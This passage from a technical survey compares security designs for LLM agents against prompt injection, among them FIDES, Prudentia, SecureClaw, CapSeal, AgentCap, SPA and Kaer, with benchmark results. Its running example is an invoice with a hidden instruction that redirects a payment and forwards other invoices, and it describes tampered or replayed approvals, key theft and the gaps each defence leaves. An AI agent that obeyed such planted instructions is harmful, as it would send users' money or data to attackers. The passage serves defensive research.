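| GPT-5 | Prudentia | 72.7 | 80.0 | 7.3 |

The basic agent has to ask about every consequential call. Adding labels and policy checks removes about a third of those questions with GPT-4o and about a fifth with GPT-5, without changing the completion rate. The earlier comparisons did not show this benefit.

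Prudentia's value depends heavily on the model. With GPT-5 it completed 73 per cent of tasks without intervention (TCR@0), against 57 per cent for FIDES, and needed less than a fifth as many interventions overall. With GPT-4o it did worse than FIDES on both measures. The paper's headline improvements over FIDES, up to 9 percentage points in TCR@0 and an intervention load up to 1.9 times lower, come from the smaller reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini and are more modest than the GPT-5 results. GPT-4o is the only one of the four that is not a reasoning model, so the planning instructions probably help only models that can follow a long and complicated set of rules.

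FIDES with GPT-5 also completed more tasks than the basic agent when help was unlimited, 79 per cent against 72. The large loss of utility that Costa and colleagues found with GPT-4o therefore seems partly due to that model's limitations. Some loss remains, since over a quarter of the tasks failed or needed a person even with Prudentia.

Kolluri and colleagues also used WASP, a benchmark in which an agent browses simulated GitLab and Reddit sites and encounters injections in posts and issues. Attackers diverted the basic agent in 15 to 61 per cent of cases, depending on the model and site. They never diverted Prudentia, which also needed no interventions. But the user only asked the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, and it can do either without reading untrusted text. FIDES achieved similar results, so WASP is a weak test of the planning that Prudentia adds.

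The extra planning makes each task more expensive. With GPT-4o, an average banking task cost 0.4 US cents for the basic planner with checks, 1.5 cents for FIDES and 3.9 cents for Prudentia. The average number of turns was 2.9, 4.5 and 6.2 respectively. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce these costs, and much of the increase comes from the long instructions that the model receives again at every turn. Four cents is little compared with the cost of a clerk's time if it prevents even one interruption, but with GPT-4o, Prudentia needed more interruptions than FIDES did.

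## SecureClaw: reference numbers for reading, exact approval for acting

FIDES keeps its labels in the code that runs the agent's loop, so an attacker who took over that code could mark a hostile email as trusted. SecureClaw, the TU Berlin design by Ma and Schmid, assumes that the attacker already has that control. Its runtime, meaning the model together with the program that runs its loop, may be entirely hostile. It may invent requests, change a recipient at the last moment, reuse an old approval or guess the names of stored data. (Adversa AI publishes an unrelated security plugin under the same name, according to Help Net Security (2026).)

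A check just before the bank's service receives a payment request can stop an unauthorized payment. But once a hostile runtime has read a secret, it can pass the secret on in a message, a log or a memory record, and blocking a later email does not make it secret again. SecureClaw therefore controls reading and acting at separate points, both outside the runtime.

### The four trusted parts

Everything that SecureClaw trusts is ordinary code:

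- The gateway handles every read of sensitive data and puts every request to act into its final form.
- The data store holds the raw values.
- The policy engine decides whether to allow a request.
- The executor is the only component that can call services that change something or send data out.

An attacker who controls the gateway or the data store can read the protected data. One who controls the policy engine can approve anything, and one who controls the executor can act without approval. As with Anderson's reference monitor, the guarantees also fail if anything can bypass these parts.

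### Reading: an ID and a short summary

When a tool returns sensitive content, the gateway puts the raw value in the data store and gives the runtime a reference ID. This is a handle of the kind that FlowFence used. The gateway can compute it as

ID = HMAC-SHA256(secret key, nonce ‖ session ‖ object)

where the nonce is a value that the gateway uses only once and ‖ joins the parts together. HMAC-SHA256 is a standard keyed digest. It turns a message and a secret key into a short string, any change to the message gives a different string, and nobody without the key can compute the right one. The ID is not an encrypted copy of the invoice, so a runtime that studies it learns nothing about the contents.

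For each ID, the data store records which caller may use it, in which session, until when, for which version of the object and for which destinations. The runtime can write the ID into its notes or pass it to another tool, but only trusted code can exchange it for the stored value. FIDES lets the planner open a variable if it accepts a more restrictive label, but SecureClaw has no such operation.

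A planner that saw only IDs could do little, so the gateway adds a short summary, such as "vendor A, amount $4.2k, due Friday". This declassifies some of the data behind the ID. Fixed rules produce the summary without a language model. They keep up to eight fields or items from each container (a record or a list) and cut each text field at 512 characters. They also replace email addresses, account numbers and web addresses with tokens, and remove certain suspicious markers and tags.

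### What the summary lets through

An instruction in plain prose contains no markers or tags, so the rules don't remove it. If it falls within the first 512 characters of a field that the summary keeps, the planner reads it. Eight text fields of that length hold 4,096 characters, which is ample room for an injection, and nested lists can hold more because the limits apply to each container separately. The summary would replace the outside address in the Acme invoice with a token, but the planner could still name that token as a recipient, since trusted code translates tokens back when it runs a tool.

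Ma and Schmid don't claim that the summary filters out attacks. Their third theorem concerns secrecy. It imagines that the store holds one of two possible values for every read, and that a hostile runtime tries to work out which. The runtime's advantage is 0 if it can only guess and 1 if it always knows. Over m reads,

advantage ≤ min(1, Σ Δᵢ) + 2 × (min(1, q × N / 2^κ) + ε)

Here Δᵢ measures how different the two possible summaries are at read i, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other term, q is the number of IDs the runtime guesses, N is the number of valid IDs at any time, κ is the length of an ID in bits (at least 128), and ε allows for imperfect randomness in the IDs. A million guesses against a thousand valid IDs would contribute less than 10⁻²⁸, so the total depends almost entirely on how much the summaries differ.

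Because the summary rules are fixed, Δ is 0 if the two summaries are identical and 1 if they differ. A single read with Δ = 1 brings the bound to 1, which gives no protection. The theorem therefore protects only the information that the summary leaves out.

Ma and Schmid tested the rules on 122 pairs of inputs that differed in one place. The summaries were identical when only an email sender, a bank account number or a web address changed, or when the change came after the 512th character or the eighth list item. They differed whenever the change was in visible free text, in a subject line, in one of the first eight items of a list, or in a counterparty's name written out in words. Malformed identifiers that the rules could not recognize also got through. The average Δ was 0.287, but this only reflects the researchers' choice of pairs, and they warn against reading it as a bound.

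The planner could thus distinguish two versions of Acme's invoice with different amounts, but not two with different account numbers. Because the account number is hidden, the planner probably can't notice if the one on the invoice differs from the one in the supplier records, so some trusted component has to compare them.

### Acting: PREVIEW and COMMIT

Since the planner may have read an injection, SecureClaw treats everything it wants to do as a proposal. The protocol for turning a proposal into an action has two phases, PREVIEW and COMMIT, and runs as follows:

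1. The runtime proposes a type of action and its inputs, such as "send email" with an invoice's ID and a recipient.
2. The gateway adds the authenticated caller, the session and any other details that affect the result, such as the channel and the version of the invoice. The runtime cannot choose the caller or the session itself.
3. The gateway writes the whole request in a fixed form, so that the same request always gives the same string, and computes a keyed digest h of that string.
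4. The policy engine checks the request against its rules. If it allows the request, it returns an approval that contains h, an action number and a time. It authenticates the approval with a second secret key.
5. At COMMIT, the executor receives the request and the approval. It writes the request in the fixed form again and recomputes the digest.
6. The executor acts only if the digests match, the approval is genuine and recent, nobody has used its action number before, and the user has confirmed the action where the policy requires this. It also checks that each ID may go to this destination. It then fetches the stored values and calls the outside service.

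Suppose the policy engine has approved sending the invoice to approver@corp.com, and a hostile runtime then changes the recipient to an attacker's address. The fixed form now contains a different recipient, so the executor computes a different digest and rejects the request. The runtime has neither key, so it can't produce a matching digest or write a new approval. Replacing the invoice after approval fails in the same way, because the request includes the version number. The runtime can still request approval for the attacker's address, but the policy engine then decides whether to allow that address.

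Ma and Schmid prove that an attacker can defeat this check only by forging an approval or finding two requests with the same digest, and both are practically impossible. The proof's other conditions are easier to get wrong. One is that the fixed form must include every detail that can change the outcome. For example, if a payment service let callers choose the source account but the form omitted it, the runtime could change the account after approval without affecting the digest.

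When the executor refuses a request, it replies with one of a fixed set of templates, which contain no protected data. The reply gives a general reason and a safe alternative, such as saving a draft and asking the user to approve it, so the agent can often continue with the task.

### The Acme invoice again

In Ma and Schmid's example, the agent sends the invoice to an approver, but their rules also cover most of what happens when the agent has to pay it. On Monday, the gateway stores Acme's invoice and returns an ID and a summary with the vendor, the amount, the due date and a token for the account number. The agent saves the ID and summary in its notes.

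On Tuesday the user starts a new conversation. If that counts as a new session, Monday's ID no longer works and the agent has to read the invoice again, which is inconvenient but safe. The saved summary doesn't expire with the session, because it is ordinary text. If the hidden instruction got into the summary on Monday, it is still in the agent's notes on Tuesday, and nothing in the ID scheme marks it as coming from an outsider.

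Suppose the planner follows the instruction and tries to forward the user's other invoices to an outside address. A rule that invoices may go only to company addresses is still enough for the policy engine to refuse the request.

Whether SecureClaw blocks a payment to the false account number depends on the policy. The planner requests a payment of 4,200 dollars to the account behind the token. Trusted code can look up the account number and compare it with a list of approved payees. But if the policy checks only whether this user may make payments, the approval is valid, the digests match, and the executor sends the money to the attacker. The protocol guarantees that the executor makes exactly the payment the policy engine approved, regardless of who owns the account.

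Ma and Schmid's payment tests don't cover this case, in which the request is wrong from the start. Each of their four attacks altered or misused an approval. One raised an approved payment from 100 to 10,000 dollars, and the others changed its recipient, forged an approval and replayed an old one. The executor refused all four and allowed the legitimate payment. With its checks off, all four attacks went through.

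### AgentLeak, a test for leaks inside the system

Ma and Schmid measured secrecy on *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), a benchmark with an unusually strict definition of a leak. It contains 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, such as scheduling a patient's follow-up appointment. Each scenario has a vault of private fields, typically 29, of which the task needs about three. A leak occurs when any of the other fields appears in one of seven channels. The large-scale tests cover three of these channels: the final answer, messages between agents, and shared memory.

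The benchmark searches for planted marker strings and known formats such as card numbers. It also uses a language model to judge whether a text reveals a private field, because a leak can be a paraphrase, such as a remark that a patient is being treated for diabetes. The model found 82 per cent of the leaks, so the counts depend on its judgement. A human expert agreed with 94 of 100 sampled detections.

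El Yagoubi and colleagues ran the scenarios on five models, with one agent coordinating another. Of the 4,979 runs, 27.2 per cent leaked through the final answer, 68.8 per cent through messages between the agents and 46.7 per cent through shared memory. In 41.7 per cent of the runs, an internal channel leaked but the final answer did not. The paper describes this figure as the share of violations that an audit of final answers would miss, but it is a share of all runs. Such an audit would miss about 60 per cent of the runs that leaked anywhere.

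Messages between agents leaked about as often without an attack (69.3 per cent) as with the strongest kind of attacker (66.3 per cent). Most of these leaks are therefore one agent sending another more information than it needs. This matters for data-protection law and gives a later attacker more to steal, but it differs from a stranger receiving a medical record, and the benchmark counts both as leaks.

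El Yagoubi and colleagues also tried a simple mediator that masked private fields in messages and memory. On 120 scenarios, it reduced internal leaks from 31.5 to 2.4 per cent, but the share of completed tasks fell from 78.6 to 73.9 per cent. In most of the lost tasks, the agents had a legitimate need to share the data.

### Results on three benchmarks

Ma and Schmid ran their main tests on gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. They used 629 attacks and 97 ordinary tasks from AgentDojo, 496 attacked scenarios from AgentLeak, and 2,000 cases from Agent Security Bench, which inserts instructions in five styles. They compared SecureClaw with three other defences. IPIGuard and DRIFT work inside the runtime to protect the planner, while Faramesh checks actions outside the model but lets the runtime read everything. Results are given as percentages.

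| Defence | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed, no attack | AgentLeak: cases with a leak | Agent Security Bench: attacks that succeeded | Agent Security Bench: tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.48 | 70.10 | 93.95 | 91.65 | 0.85 |
| IPIGuard | 15.26 | 64.95 | 78.63 | 99.60 | 22.05 |
| DRIFT | 2.38 | 59.79 | 72.18 | 87.75 | 0.45 |
| Faramesh | 22.89 | 60.82 | 93.95 | 0.00 | 3.70 |
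| SecureClaw | 0.64 | 60.82 | 3.23 | 0.00 | 88.90 |

SecureClaw allowed 4 successful attacks out of 629 on AgentDojo, 16 leaks out of 496 on AgentLeak and no successful attacks out of 2,000 on Agent Security Bench. It completed 59 of the 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks, while the undefended agent completed 68.

The AgentLeak result is the most informative. Faramesh leaked exactly as often as no defence, which is expected if the runtime has already read the secrets before any action comes up for approval. On Agent Security Bench, both systems stopped every attack, but SecureClaw completed far more of the tasks than Faramesh, which completed 3.7 per cent. Most of that gap can't be due to the replies that suggest a safe alternative, which Ma and Schmid credit, because on a sample of 50 cases SecureClaw completed 70 per cent without those replies and 86 per cent with them. Ma and Schmid wrote the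 policies for Faramesh themselves, which may explain some of the gap.

The AgentDojo utility figure also needs care because the planner writes tokens where the benchmark expects real addresses. Trusted code translates them when it runs a tool and again before scoring. The translation inside tool calls is part of the design. In a separate set of runs, SecureClaw completed 56.7 per cent of ordinary tasks with translation and 46.4 per cent without it.

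Ma and Schmid also ran CaMeL, the Google DeepMind system that turns a request into a program, on the same AgentDojo cases. It allowed no attacks but completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, about half as many as SecureClaw. They had to connect it to the benchmark through an adapter, so CaMeL's developers might get a better score.

### Testing the two controls separately

To find out which control stops the leaks, Ma and Schmid switched each one off on a small sample of 24 attacked AgentLeak cases.

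| Configuration | Leaks in messages between agents | Leaks in shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| Both controls | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| IDs only | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| PREVIEW and COMMIT only | 5 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
| Neither | 6 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

The IDs stop these leaks, and the approval protocol has little or no effect on them. The memory figures rest on one or two cases and would mean little alone. With neither control, messages leaked in a quarter of the sample's cases, compared with 93 per cent for an undefended agent on the full benchmark. Ma and Schmid say that the sample is not comparable with the full test, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for any particular leak rate.

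SecureClaw's designers tested the approval protocol by attacking the executor directly. They made 25 attempts to get an unauthorized action past it, using altered recipients, expired or replayed approvals, approvals from other sessions and damaged authentication codes. The executor refused all 25 and accepted four legitimate requests. Because the designers wrote the attacks themselves, the test shows that the code follows the protocol but is weaker evidence of how it would handle attacks they didn't think of.

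The checks add little delay compared with the 500 to 2,000 milliseconds a model typically needs to respond. A policy check took about 15 milliseconds on average, or 149 with an optional setup that splits the decision between two servers so that neither sees the whole request. Ma and Schmid measured these times on a single computer, so separate servers would add network time, and the test mostly covered policy checks rather than completed actions.

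They later repeated Agent Security Bench on four more models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and the small open model Qwen3-8B. None of the 2,000 attacks succeeded on any of them, and all five models completed between 83.6 and 94.2 per cent of tasks. When three of the new models ran without a defence, between 49.8 and 85.4 per cent of the attacks succeeded. This is good evidence that the protection does not depend on the model's own resistance, at least for these attacks. The evidence on secrecy is thinner, with only a 50-case AgentLeak check on Claude Sonnet 4, which found no leaks. The full AgentDojo results all come from the original small model.

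### Permitted actions on the wrong target

All four attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo used actions that the policy allowed. In three, the action went to a person or account the attacker chose, and in the fourth, the agent changed the wrong object in the user's workspace. The approvals were valid, and the executor carried out the approved actions. A rule like "this agent may send messages" doesn't distinguish the right recipient from the wrong one.

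The remedy is a more detailed policy stating which agent may send which document to whom, and at what stage of the task. Someone has to write and maintain those rules, and they are hard to write in advance if users ask for new things every day. SecureClaw can reliably enforce a list of approved payees, for example, but the company has to supply the list and keep it current.

Of the 16 leaks on AgentLeak, 15 were in the final answer and one was in a message between agents. Ma and Schmid did not establish a common cause. The summary and the final answer are both meant to release information, so a more selective summary might prevent some of these leaks, though it would also give the planner less information.

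The gateway can also protect only the fields it recognizes as sensitive. Ma and Schmid tested this by making it miss protected fields at random, and then counted the attacked scenarios in which a protected value appeared:

| Protected fields missed | Scenarios with a leak (of 496) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18 |
| 5% | 44 |
| 10% | 65 |
| 20% | 85 |

This count uses a different detector from the main test, so one can't add these leaks to the 16. Marking too many fields as sensitive did much less harm. With up to 20 per cent of harmless fields wrongly marked, nothing leaked and the agent still completed about 82 per cent of its tasks.

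Even a good classifier misses a protected field in many tasks, because each task has so many fields. One that saw the field names and the privacy instruction, but not the values, found 99.2 per cent of the protected fields, yet in 117 of the 996 tasks (about 12 per cent) it missed at least one. A more cautious method that works from the data's schema had no leaks in any of the 996 scenarios, and 85.9 per cent of tasks were completed. If a company has to choose, hiding too many fields seems clearly better than exposing protected ones.

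### Keys an agent can use but not see

An agent also needs credentials, such as the key that lets it call a bank's payment service, and anyone who copies such a key can use it. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) keeps credentials in a trusted broker. The agent asks the broker for permission to make a certain kind of request and receives a handle that works only in its own session, for a limited time and number of calls. The broker checks each request's destination, method and format, adds the key, and removes credentials from the reply. For commands on a remote server, it also requires a fixed form and checks the server's identity.

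In tests where a prompt tried to make the agent reveal a web service key, CapSeal never revealed it, while the two comparison systems, which gave the agent the key directly, revealed it every time. Jin and colleagues also tested whether an agent would use a key for something it wasn't permitted to do, but no system did, even the unprotected ones, so the test doesn't show whether CapSeal helps. For Acme's invoice, CapSeal would stop the hidden instruction from stealing the bank key. A format check alone would not stop the false payment, because the attacker's account number has the same format as Acme's.

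### Permission for a single call

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) ties permission to each individual call and also checks where the call's arguments came from. Before each call, the agent states a purpose from a fixed list, and a policy engine decides whether to issue a signed token. In the paper's sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment, and the agent must already have permission to check the balance. A separate gateway verifies the token before the call reaches the tool. The stated purpose is weak evidence because the model supplies it, and a prompt injection can make the model state a false one, so most of the protection has to come from the other checks.

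The sample policy also marks the payment's recipient as a protected argument. AgentCap records which values came from trusted sources, such as the user's request, and which came from free text written by others. If the recipient appears only in untrusted text, AgentCap refuses the call. This would stop the payment to the false account in Acme's invoice. Like a FIDES rule that requires a trusted account number, it would also stop a legitimate payment if the account number appeared only on the invoice.

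On 949 AgentDojo attacks, AgentCap reduced the attack success rate from 45.63 to 5.09 per cent with GPT-4o and from 33.23 per cent to zero with GPT-5.4. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 3.1 and 7.2 percentage points respectively. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, AgentCap reduced the attack success rate from 23.24 to 8.63 per cent with GPT-4o and from 11.95 per cent to zero with GPT-5.4. These results come from single runs, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the AgentDojo policies from descriptions of the benchmark's own tasks. A company that doesn't know its users' requests in advance would probably see a larger drop in completed tasks.

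Some of the attacks that still worked with GPT-4o only changed the agent's answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. In the others, the attacker's value was in an argument that the policy did not protect or came from a field that nobody had labelled. AgentCap also does not yet carry its record of sources into persistent memory. If the agent saves the account number on Monday, the system has no record on Tuesday that the number came from the invoice.

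## SPA: the whole plan checked before anything runs

In Girrens and Wang's SPA, the planner first writes down everything the agent will do for a request, and ordinary code checks the whole plan before any tool runs. The other designs check later. FIDES checks each tool call when the agent reaches it, and SecureClaw checks each action just before carrying it out. SPA also keeps a record of where data came from even after the agent has saved it, which AgentCap does not yet do.

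### One call to the planner

SPA calls the planner once per request. The planner receives the request, a record of earlier requests in the session, the list of available tools and short descriptions of stored results. It never receives the output of a tool. It returns a complete plan in JSON, a common text format for structured data, and trusted code does the rest:

1. A validator checks that the plan is well formed, for example that it defines every variable before using it.
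2. A checker works out where data would flow and compares each flow with the tools' policies.
3. An interpreter runs the plan exactly as written.
4. SPA stores the results for later requests.

If any of this fails, SPA abandons the request and reports the failure rather than returning the error to the planner for another attempt. Girrens and Wang argue that the planner could otherwise keep adjusting an unsafe plan until the checker accepted it, and that errors arising from tool outputs would give an attacker a way back into the planner's context.

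An instruction hidden in an invoice therefore can't add, remove or reorder tool calls. An attacker can still stop a plan partway through, because the interpreter ends the request if a tool returns data in the wrong format. Emails and payments already sent are not reversed.

### Six kinds of step

A plan can contain only these steps:

- `retrieve` loads a stored result from an earlier request.
- `tool` calls a tool, and is the only step that can change anything outside the agent.
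- `q-llm` sends data and a question to a quarantined model, which must answer in a format that the planner has specified.
- `display` shows text or values to the user.
- `condition` tests a value and runs one of two branches.
- `loop` repeats some steps for every item in a collection.

A step's inputs can be fixed values, variables, fields of variables, or lists and records made from these. The language has no arithmetic, text templates or user-defined functions. If a plan could fill in a template such as "Dear {name}, your balance is {balance}", the checker would have to interpret the template to find out which data the message contains, and an error in that interpretation could let secret data through without its label. Without these features, the checker can find every value a step depends on by reading the step's inputs.

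Conditions are just as limited. They can use only eight fixed tests, such as "equal", "less than" and "exists", and can't join tests with "and" or "or", so the planner has to nest one condition inside another. A tool or the quarantined model has to do any calculations. To pay half of an invoice, for example, the plan would pass the amount to one of them, and the result would keep the invoice's label.

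### How labels pass through a plan

Each deployment defines its own levels of secrecy and trust. In the simplest case, "public" is below "private" and "untrusted" is below "trusted". Every tool has a policy that sets the most secret data it may receive and the least trusted data it will accept. The policy also labels what the tool returns. For example, if a mailbox tool's results are always labelled private and untrusted, the checker can label an email before the agent fetches it.

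Data may flow from a source to a destination only if

C(source) ⊑ C(destination) and I(destination) ⊑ I(source)

where C is the level of secrecy, I is the level of trust and ⊑ means "is at or below". The first condition is Bell and LaPadula's rule and the second is Biba's.

The checker goes through the plan from top to bottom. Fixed values written by the planner get the label of the user's request, because the planner has read no tool outputs. A tool's result gets a label that combines the labels of the tool's inputs with the tool's own output label. An answer from the quarantined model gets the combined label of everything that model read. FIDES can treat a yes/no answer as less risky than free text, but SPA gives both the same label.

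Labels on data don't cover the decision to run a step. For this, the checker keeps a program-counter label, named after the part of a processor that tracks which instruction comes next. It starts with the label of the user's request. At a condition, the checker combines it with the labels of the values in the test and applies the result to every step in both branches, since it can't know in advance which branch will run. In a loop it does the same with the label of the collection, which determines how often the steps run. The label it checks for any step is then

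step label = program-counter label combined with the labels of all inputs

The program-counter label also prevents some leaks. Suppose a plan sends the word "hello" to an outsider only if an employee earns more than a certain amount. The word is public, but the outsider learns something about the salary by receiving it. The program-counter label inside the branch is private, so the checker rejects the plan. The secrecy policy in FIDES does not cover such implicit flows.

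After the conditional ends, the program-counter label returns to its earlier value. Later steps can't use variables defined inside a branch, so an untrusted test doesn't have to restrict the rest of the plan. In FIDES, by contrast, once the planner opens an untrusted answer, all its later decisions count as untrusted.

### A plan that fails the check

Suppose a user types Acme's correct account number and asks the agent to pay Acme 4,200 dollars if its latest email says that the goods have shipped. The planner might write:

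```
tool      read_latest_email(sender: "Acme")         -> email
q-llm     "Have the goods shipped?" (email)         -> answer
condition answer.shipped equals true
    tool  send_money(recipient: account from request,
                     amount: 4200)
```

The payment tool accepts only trusted data. The integrity labels, which are what matter here, work out as follows:

| Item | Label | Reason |
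|---|---|---|
| Recipient and amount | trusted | The user typed them |
| `email` | untrusted | The mailbox tool's output label |
| `answer` | untrusted | The quarantined model read the email |
| Program counter in the branch | untrusted | The test used `answer` |
| `send_money` step | untrusted | Trusted inputs combined with an untrusted program counter |

The flow rule requires "trusted" to be at or below "untrusted" here, and it isn't. The checker rejects the whole plan, so the agent never opens the mailbox.

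Both of the payment's arguments are correct, so a check on arguments alone would have allowed it. But anyone who can send a convincing email in Acme's name could then decide when the company pays. The refusal is justified if that matters, although plenty of companies pay when a supplier confirms shipment. FIDES could allow this payment under its relaxed policy for yes/no answers.

SPA's rule for the user's screen is more lenient. If a `display` step contains a value that the screen's policy does not allow, SPA replaces that value with a redaction marker and shows the rest.

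### Value, label and description

After a successful request, SPA stores each result from a tool or the quarantined model in three parts: a value, a label and a description. The value is the data itself, which only the interpreter can load. The label is the one the checker worked out. Later planners use the description to learn what the result is. It contains the data's format, the purpose of the step, the meaning of its output and a reference to the request that produced it.

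The planner writes the purpose and meaning into the plan before the tool runs, so an attacker's text in the invoice can't get into them. SecureClaw's summaries, by contrast, can carry a hidden instruction. The disadvantage of SPA's descriptions is that they contain little information. A planner can learn that a stored result has an amount and a due date, but not that the amount is 4,200 dollars or the due date is Friday.

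To use a stored result, a later plan must contain a `retrieve` step. The checker then restores the stored label and combines it with the current program-counter label, so an untrusted value stays untrusted after it is saved and reloaded.

This scheme depends on hiding the values from the planner. Any fixed value the planner writes into a plan gets the same label as the user's request. If the planner could read an attacker's account number and copy it into a payment step, the number would count as trusted.

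### The invoice from Monday to Tuesday

Applied to the Acme invoice, SPA's rules would allow a plan like this on Monday:

```
tool     fetch_invoice(supplier: "Acme")             -> invoice
q-llm    extract vendor, amount, account, due date   -> details
display  "I have saved the details of Acme's invoice."
```

The quarantined model reads the hidden instruction to forward the user's other invoices, but it has no tools, and the plan contains no step that forwards anything. The instruction could still make the model extract a wrong amount. SPA stores the extracted details, including the attacker's account number, as private and untrusted.

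On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. The planner finds a description of stored invoice details and writes:

```
retrieve  details from Monday                        -> bill
tool      send_money(recipient: bill.account,
                     amount: bill.amount)
```

The planner has done what the user asked without reading the invoice. At the `retrieve` step, the checker restores the label "private, untrusted". The payment tool requires trusted inputs, so the checker rejects the plan and the attacker gets no money.

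SPA would also have blocked payment of a genuine invoice, because that comes from outside too. Taking a trusted account number from the company's supplier records would not be enough, because SPA checks the combined label of all the arguments, so an untrusted amount alone would block the call. Unlike SPA, FIDES can express a rule that requires a trusted recipient but accepts an amount from the invoice.

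The payment goes through if the account comes from a trusted record and the user types the amount. The user could also type the account number. But if the screen's policy allows untrusted text, the agent can display the invoice, and the user may copy the attacker's account number from it into the next request. SPA trusts everything in the user's request, so the number would pass the check.

Girrens and Wang accept that SPA blocks legitimate work and has no endorsement mechanism. They suggest labelling individual fields, setting separate requirements for each argument, and allowing endorsement after an explicit check. An accounts department would need at least one of these changes to pay invoices with SPA.

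### Results for one request and for several

In AgentDojo, every task is a single request to a fresh agent, so nothing an agent saves can affect it later. Girrens and Wang therefore built AgentDojo-MQ, which splits each of the 97 tasks into two to five requests. They mapped by hand which results the later steps of each task need. A program then cut the task at those points, GPT-5.4 wrote a natural request for each part, and Girrens and Wang reviewed the requests. One task first asks the agent to find a networking event in the calendar and later asks for the invitees' email addresses. The attacker's text is present from the start, and the benchmark scores the outcome after the last request.

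They used gpt-5.4-nano with high reasoning effort as both planner and quarantined model, and ran 949 attacks on each configuration. The injected text was written with knowledge of the tools the task needed. All figures are percentages.

| Configuration | AgentDojo: tasks completed, no attack | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo-MQ: tasks completed, no attack | AgentDojo-MQ: attacks that succeeded |
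|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label checks | 53.0 | 0.4 | 62.5 | 0.3 |
| Label checks | 29.0 | 0.0 | 35.3 | 0.2 |
| No label checks, planner sees stored values | – | – | 65.9 | 0.6 |

With the label checks on, no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo and 0.2 per cent (two runs) succeeded on AgentDojo-MQ. These are probably the two travel runs in which AgentDojo's scoring recorded a successful attack even though SPA had refused the plan.

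The checks had few attacks left to stop, since only four succeeded on AgentDojo without them, all on the same banking task. The quarantined model read the attacker's text, and its answer then reached tools that should accept only trusted data. Three attacks caused unauthorized transfers and one changed the user's password. They resemble the false account number in Acme's invoice.

The fixed plan probably stopped most of the others, but the experiment can't confirm this because it did not include an ordinary agent that reads tool outputs as it works. The model itself may have provided some of the protection. The AgentCap tests on an unprotected GPT-5.4 suggest that models of this generation are still vulnerable, though gpt-5.4-nano is a different model.

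The checks reduced utility by 24 percentage points on AgentDojo and 27 on AgentDojo-MQ. On AgentDojo, the checker rejected about 53 per cent of plans, typically because they passed untrusted tool output to a tool that required trusted input. Utility fell by 35 points in travel, 29 in Slack and 25 in the workspace, but by only 6 in banking. The banking figure may understate the loss, because a task could count as complete even if its plan was rejected. In another configuration, five of the 16 banking tasks counted as complete although the agent had done nothing, because the starting state already satisfied the benchmark's test.

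Girrens and Wang measured how well the descriptions work by looking at requests that needed an earlier result. When the earlier request had stored a suitable one, the later plan retrieved it in 95.4 per cent of cases without label checks and 89.9 per cent with them. Often there was nothing to retrieve because the earlier request had failed. Counting those cases as misses lowers the figures to 80.1 and 73.4 per cent. A planner can evidently recognize a stored result from its description, at least in short sessions with few results to choose from.

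Showing the stored values to the planner raised utility by only 3.4 points. It also raised the attack success rate from 0.3 to 0.6 per cent, or about three more runs out of 949. The injected text was not written to stay in memory and affect a later request, so this is weak evidence either way about delayed attacks. Girrens and Wang also call it a weak test of that danger.

### When the plan has to change

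Most AgentDojo tasks suit a planner that has to decide everything in advance. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) count only six of the 97 tasks as requiring an agent to change its plan along the way. When a user asks to pay a bill stored in a named file, for example, the planner can decide at the start to read the file and then send money.

The AgentDyn benchmark has 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life, all requiring replanning. An average task takes 7.1 steps, about twice as many as in AgentDojo. For example, a shop may email the invoice instead of displaying it, or GitHub may reject a change because someone else has edited the same project, so the agent has to fetch the newer version before trying again. The data also contains helpful instructions from third parties, so an agent that ignores every instruction it finds will fail.

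In one scenario, the bank requires a one-time password for any transaction above 500 dollars and emails it to the user. Acme's 4,200-dollar payment would need a password at such a bank. If SPA's planner had not foreseen this, the plan would have no step for reading the email, and the payment would fail. Even if the plan included that step, the password would be untrusted because it came from the mailbox, so a payment tool that accepts only trusted data could not receive it.

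Li and colleagues tested CaMeL, which, like SPA, commits to a program before it reads any tool output. They did not test SPA itself. CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks with any of twelve models, while GPT-4o without a defence completed 53 per cent. DRIFT, which starts from a plan but can approve changes to it, completed 30 per cent with GPT-4o and reduced the attack success rate from 37.8 to 0.8 per cent.

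A fixed plan may not be the only cause of that zero. *AutoDojo* (2026), a later benchmark paper, leaves CaMeL out of its tests on AgentDyn because the system needs extensive policies for each setting. Li and colleagues also chose tasks that need replanning, so their results don't show how often ordinary users would run into the problem. The requests are often clear enough, since *AutoDojo* classifies 18 of the 60 as fully specified, 30 as leaving a parameter open and only 12 as leaving an action open. Much of the difficulty seems to come from obstacles that appear during the work, which a more precise request would not remove.

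*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026), a position paper, argues that agents in changing environments need to replan, because an agent that can't will sometimes repeat the same failing call and never finish. It is difficult to tell the planner what went wrong without showing it text that an attacker may have written.

Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Kaer*, propose a way to do this in systems where a central planner divides a task among several agents. An agent that fails must give the planner a reason from a fixed list and can send it nothing else. The planner can then change only the unfinished part of the plan, using a fixed set of repairs, and trusted code checks the new plan against the policies. The fixed list of reasons serves the same purpose as the limited answers in FIDES.

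With gpt-5.6-sol, Kaer blocked 92.3 per cent of attacks and completed 64.3 per cent of ordinary tasks. ControlValve, a defence that allows replanning only within limits set at the start, blocked 69.8 per cent and completed 54.3 per cent. Mallick and colleagues built the benchmark themselves. Most attacks that still worked used false results from an agent, and Kaer's basic design does not verify those results. Kaer might help an agent recover when the bank asks for a password, but it would not detect the false account number.

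SPA's ban on second attempts seems stricter than necessary when the checker refuses a plan. No tool has yet run for that request, so a message such as "the payment's recipient is untrusted" need not contain anything an attacker wrote, and a revised plan would have to pass the same check. The planner might exploit a gap in the policies after enough attempts, but a small limit on retries would reduce that risk. Retries could help with some refused plans, though not when the task itself requires untrusted data to reach a trusted tool.

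### Planning without tool descriptions

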